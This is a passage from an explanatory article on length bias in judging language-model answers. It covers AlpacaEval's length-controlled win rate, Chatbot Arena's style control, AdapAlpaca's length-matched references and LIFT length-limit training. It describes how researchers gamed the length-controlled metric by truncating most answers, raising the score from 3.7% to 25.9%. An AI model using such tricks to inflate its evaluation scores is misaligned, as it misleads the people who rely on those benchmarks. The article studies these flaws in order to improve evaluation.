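| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9% / 16% / 23% | 22% / 30% / 34% |
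| Claude 2.1 | 9% / 16% / 24% | 18% / 25% / 30% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14% / 18% / 25% | 23% / 24% / 23% |

Under the controlled win rate, a developer can no longer gain 14 points by prompting GPT-4 Turbo to give more detail. But if some of that detail was useful, the controlled win rate also removes the part of the gain that was deserved.

Length-controlled win rates can still be gamed somewhat. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), by a team from Meta and New York University, varied the word limits given to one model, and its length-controlled win rate ranged from 23% to 29%.

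Dubois and colleagues tried to game the length-controlled win rate by cutting GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except for those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%, because nearly all the losing answers were short and the regression attributed the losses to length. The team then added a mild penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression would attribute poor results to the model's weakness before attributing them to length. This reduced the rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure. Correcting for length can therefore give a model credit for content it left out.

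A simpler alternative, the length-balanced win rate, averages two win rates, one for instructions where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and one for those where it is shorter. The same attack raised this measure by 40.8 points. Each group of instructions counts for half of the result, however small it is, and the few intact answers could dominate one group.

### Style control in Chatbot Arena

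Chatbot Arena ranks models by people's votes, using a Bradley-Terry model with a strength β for each model. In August 2024, LMSYS, the group that ran the site, added differences in style to the formula. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, which gives

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma^\top z\big)$$

where z contains the differences in length and in the numbers of markdown lists, headers and bold passages. For length, the difference is

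$$\frac{|y_A| - |y_B|}{|y_A| + |y_B|}$$

before a final rescaling. Twenty extra tokens therefore count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). The ranking then uses only the β values. All models share the same coefficient for length, whereas AlpacaEval's regression fits one for each model.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
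|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the rescaling gives each feature a standard deviation of one, a length advantage of one standard deviation raises the chance of winning against an equally strong model from 50% to 56%. Length is the dominant feature. The coefficient for lists drops from 0.111 to 0.031 once the regression includes length, so most of the apparent effect of lists came from the length of the answers that contain them. But the coefficient for length could shrink in the same way if the regression included completeness, which the site does not measure.

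The rankings changed noticeably:

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

LMSYS warned that length may correlate with real quality. For example, a model that writes out its reasoning may give longer answers that are more often correct. The group hoped to run randomised trials to separate the effects of length and quality.

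LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the method with emoji counts and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. Arena, as the site is now called, cautions that this analysis is still observational, so an unmeasured feature could explain part of what the regression attributes to style.

### Matching answers by length

Hu and colleagues argue that avoiding unequal lengths is better than correcting for them afterwards. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, has five GPT-4 reference answers for each AlpacaEval instruction, written to fit ranges of 0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000 words. The judge compares a model's answer with the reference in the same range.

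The team tested the method on the concise and detailed GPT-4 answers described earlier. The table shows win rates against GPT-4's ordinary answers and against references of matched length.

| Prompt asked for | People, ordinary reference | Length-controlled estimate | People, matched reference | GPT-4 judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concision | 11% | 35% | 30% | 28% |
| Detail | 62% | 54% | 56% | 55% |
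| Detail, relevance and logic | 67% | 49% | 59% | 58% |

With matched references, the judge and the human raters differed by only about a point. Hu and colleagues criticise the length-controlled win rate because it differed from the human verdicts by 16 points on average. But those verdicts were on answers of unequal length, which the measure is not meant to predict. Its average error is about 6 points when it is compared with human verdicts on the matched pairs. The largest error is for the answers that were meant to be detailed, relevant and logical. People chose these 59% of the time at matched length, but the length-controlled win rate was 49%, as one would expect if the correction removed credit for content along with credit for length.

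The matching is rough for short answers. A 30-word reply and a 180-word reference fall into the same range, although the reference is six times as long, while two answers in the top range can differ in length by at most a quarter. This may be one reason concise answers still won only 30% of the time.

AdapAlpaca can also show how much of a gain from training remains when answers are of similar length. The researchers compared TÜLU 2, a family of open models, before and after DPO, which lengthened its answers by about 80 words. For the model with 70 billion parameters, the win rate rose by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and 7.0 points on AdapAlpaca. For the smallest model, with 7 billion, it rose by 4.7 and 3.2 points. Between 68% and 84% of the gain therefore remained. But win rates before DPO were higher on AdapAlpaca, and a win rate of 11% is easier to raise by a point than one of 7%. In log-odds,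 the scale of the Bradley-Terry model, only 53% to 67% of the gain remained.

Length bias does not explain all of the remaining gain. After DPO, the longer answers were compared with longer references, which also had room for more content.

### Answers the model would not have written

An equal-length comparison is confounded when a better model writes more because it has more to say. Suppose a model answers questions about medicines, and half the questions call for a warning that the baseline leaves out. The model adds the warning in 60 extra words and otherwise matches the baseline word for word. Where it adds the warning, it leads by two points, one for the warning and one for length, as in the comparison of B with A. On the other questions, the two score the same.

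The raw win rate is the average of 88% and 50%, or 69%. Without the judge's length bias, it would be the average of 73% and 50%, or 62%. But a regression on length and model attributes the whole advantage to length, because the model has an advantage only where its answer is longer. Its length-controlled win rate is therefore 50%, which gives it no credit for the warnings. The length term includes the total effect of writing more, not just the direct effect of length. AlpacaEval's term for instruction difficulty and its penalty on φ may preserve some of the credit, but neither measures whether the extra words contain a warning.

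The 50% also doesn't describe anything the model would write under a word limit. With only 60 words, the model might omit the warning, or it might keep the warning and omit a mild side effect, but the regression's data include neither answer.

Matching answers by length has the same problem. In the earlier worked example, content and padding varied independently, each with a variance of 1. Suppose model Y's answers are one unit longer than model X's on average. The table shows how much more content Y's answers have overall, and how much more they have than X's answers of the same length.

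| What Y's extra unit consists of | Y's lead in content, all answers | Y's lead in content, equal length |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 1 | 0.5 |
| Half content, half padding | 0.5 | 0 |
| Padding | 0 | −0.5 |

When Y has one more unit of content, half of its lead disappears. Y's answers that are only as long as X's tend to contain less than Y usually includes, and X's answers that are as long as Y's tend to contain more than X usually includes. A regression on length gives the same 0.5, because the judge scores Y 1.2 points higher on average and the slope of 0.7 per unit of length removes 0.7 of that.

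Matching existing answers also discards every pair whose lengths do not overlap. If X never writes more than 150 words and Y never writes fewer than 200, there is nothing left to compare. A regression would still give a result, but only by extending its curve to lengths for which it has no data. If the lengths overlap slightly, matching compares X's longest answers with Y's shortest, so X's answers may be padded on the same questions where Y's are cut short.

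AdapAlpaca can keep every question only because GPT-4 writes reference answers of the required length. It has to compare a 900-word reply to the question about garlic with a 900-word reference, which is likely to be full of padding. A 150-word reference for a complicated question may leave out something essential. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that fitting an answer to a length can change its meaning or quality.

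Kim and colleagues constructed their equal-length training pairs with deliberate differences in content, which makes them safer in this respect than pairs of answers that happened to be equally long.

### When equal length is the right question

Sometimes the reader's time or the available space is fixed. A pharmacy may have room for 60 words on a label, a voice assistant may have ten seconds, and a nurse may read only what fits on a phone screen. It is then useful to compare how much each model gives the reader within that limit. In the table above, a model that pads should lose at equal length, because its 60 words contain less information.

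Even then, the developer should ask both models to write within the limit. With a statistical adjustment, the developer can only guess how well a model would choose what to leave out, and that choice determines whether the 60-word label mentions ibuprofen.

The better way for a developer to test the judge is to vary the length of answers and keep their correctness fixed, not to make their lengths equal. *One Bias After Another* runs a test like this with mathematics problems.

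### Making the limit part of the request

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* observes that many requests do not specify how long the answer should be. Someone who asks for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff could want a few sentences or several pages. The researchers therefore put a word limit in front of 802 AlpacaEval instructions. Each limit was the length of the shortest of three answers, by GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, and that shortest answer became the reference.

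An answer over the limit loses automatically. Otherwise, a GPT-4 judge compares it with the reference, seeing the original instruction without the limit. The benchmark can therefore report how often a model breaks the limit separately from how often it wins. The limit is the reference's length, so a valid answer can't be longer than the reference. However, a length-biased judge would still favour a model that writes up to the limit.

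To train models for this task, the researchers took 3,200 preference pairs written by people and dropped those whose answers differed by fewer than ten words. They turned each remaining pair into two new ones:

| Original pair | Limit ten words above the longer answer | Limit between the two lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer is longer | Label stays | Label flips, because the chosen answer breaks the limit |
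| Chosen answer is shorter | Label stays | Label stays |

Suppose B, with 120 words, is the preferred answer in an original pair, and A, with 60, is the rejected one. B is still preferred under a limit of 130 words, but a limit of 80 reverses the preference because B exceeds it. The researchers train the policy with DPO on both the original pairs and the 5,954 new ones, so the training data still includes the preference for B when there is no limit. They call this length-instruction fine-tuning, or LIFT.

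In the results below, the last column is the win rate among answers within the limit, calculated from the other two.

| Model | Over the limit | Win rate | Win rate within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 49.3% | 29.2% | 58% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 10.2% | 38.5% | 43% |
| Llama 2 70B, ordinary DPO | 65.8% | 4.6% | 13% |
| Llama 2 70B, LIFT | 7.1% | 13.6% | 15% |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary DPO | 58.1% | 5.0% | 12% |
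| Llama 3 8B, LIFT | 6.1% | 11.1% | 12% |

GPT-4 Turbo had a lower win rate than Llama 3 70B because it broke the limit about half the time. When it kept to the limit, it won more often. LIFT roughly tripled the win rate of Llama 2 70B, but nearly all of the gain came from keeping to the limit, and the answers that did so were hardly better than before. Comparing only the answers that kept to the limit is imperfect, because a model that often breaks it may keep to it mainly on questions that are easy to answer briefly.

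The training pairs help to explain this pattern. With an 80-word limit, the flipped pair trains the policy to prefer A to B, even though A omits the ibuprofen warning. A good 80-word answer would keep the warning and drop something less important. Neither answer does this, so the policy learns to meet the limit but not which content to keep.

A model can obey a length limit without giving a useful answer, as one of the team's own examples shows. When a user asks for help improving their handwriting and sets a limit of 20 words, the LIFT model replies only that it would be happy to help. With a limit of 40, it gives actual advice. In tests that measured only length, the researchers scaled the limits down to as little as a tenth of their original values. The Llama 2 model trained with LIFT still broke them less than 10% of the time, while the model trained with ordinary DPO broke nearly all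 of the strictest ones.

### One answer under two requests

Reward models can favour length without being able to apply a length limit. In *Disentangling Length Bias In Preference Learning Via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on pairs from the same dataset. When they replaced the prompt with an empty or unrelated one, the models preferred the same answer as before more than 85% of the time, so the question hardly affected the result. When both answers suited the question but only one met a stated length limit, the models did no better than chance at picking that one.

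Training on LIFT-style pairs, with minimum lengths added, soon taught the reward models to apply the limits. But their accuracy on quality improved at first, then declined. A reward model can get a flipped pair right just by counting words, so it can learn from these pairs without evaluating the content.

Cai and colleagues therefore compare one answer under two prompts. Let x be the original prompt, x₁ the same prompt with a limit that the chosen answer y_w breaks, and x₂ the prompt with a limit that the rejected answer y_l meets. The additional loss is

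$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x_1, y_w)\big) - \lambda\log\sigma\big(r(x_2, y_l) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where λ is normally 1. Answer B should score higher without a limit than with a limit of 80 words. Answer A should score higher with that limit than without one. Since the answer is the same on both sides of each comparison, neither its quality nor its length can decide the result. Only its fit to the request can. Unlike LIFT, the method never labels A as better than B.

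Cai and colleagues, who presented the work at the ICLR conference in 2026, train on both these pairs and the original ones. They report that their reward models outperformed the alternatives, including ODIN, across model families and sizes. Models trained with a DPO version of the method had the highest win rates for quality and wrote shorter answers than models trained with the other methods they tested.

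To measure quality, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, so that the chosen answer was longer in one version and shorter in the other. Like other tests that rely on rewrites, this one is fair to complete answers only if GPT-4o kept their content when shortening them.

### When the user states no length

Most people don't give a word limit. The LIFT researchers also ran AlpacaEval without limits and concluded that their training had done no harm. The arrows show the change from ordinary DPO to LIFT.

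| Starting model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 13.1% → 15.4% | 8.6% → 9.9% | 211 → 220 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 23.3% → 20.5% | 12.6% → 12.9% | 218 → 242 |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.9% → 15.7% | 7.8% → 7.2% | 188 → 158 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.3% → 26.5% | 25.8% → 22.7% | 308 → 285 |

The results are more mixed than that, although no model got clearly worse on both measures. The default answer length rose for both Llama 2 models and fell for both Llama 3 models. On MT-Bench, again without limits, LIFT increased the average length of Llama 2 70B's answers from 189 to 275 words.

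This is unsurprising, because the pairs without a limit keep their original labels. If people chose some of the longer answers out of length bias, the policy still learns that bias for ordinary requests.

The same is true in principle of Cai and colleagues' method. A reward model could satisfy all the new comparisons by adding points when an answer meets a stated limit and subtracting points when it breaks one, while keeping any preference for length it had under the original prompt. Cai and colleagues expect that learning about length explicitly will reduce the hidden bias, and their reported results support this, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

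A developer can also set the missing length limit based on context, such as whether the user is speaking to a voice assistant or reading on a laptop. But the device doesn't indicate how much detail the question needs. An app that adds a 60-word limit to every request would apply it to a question about garlic and to one about blood thinners. Anthropic instructed Claude 3 to answer very simple questions briefly and complex ones thoroughly. Bu and colleagues' adaptive reward model is designed to learn a similar distinction from preference labels.
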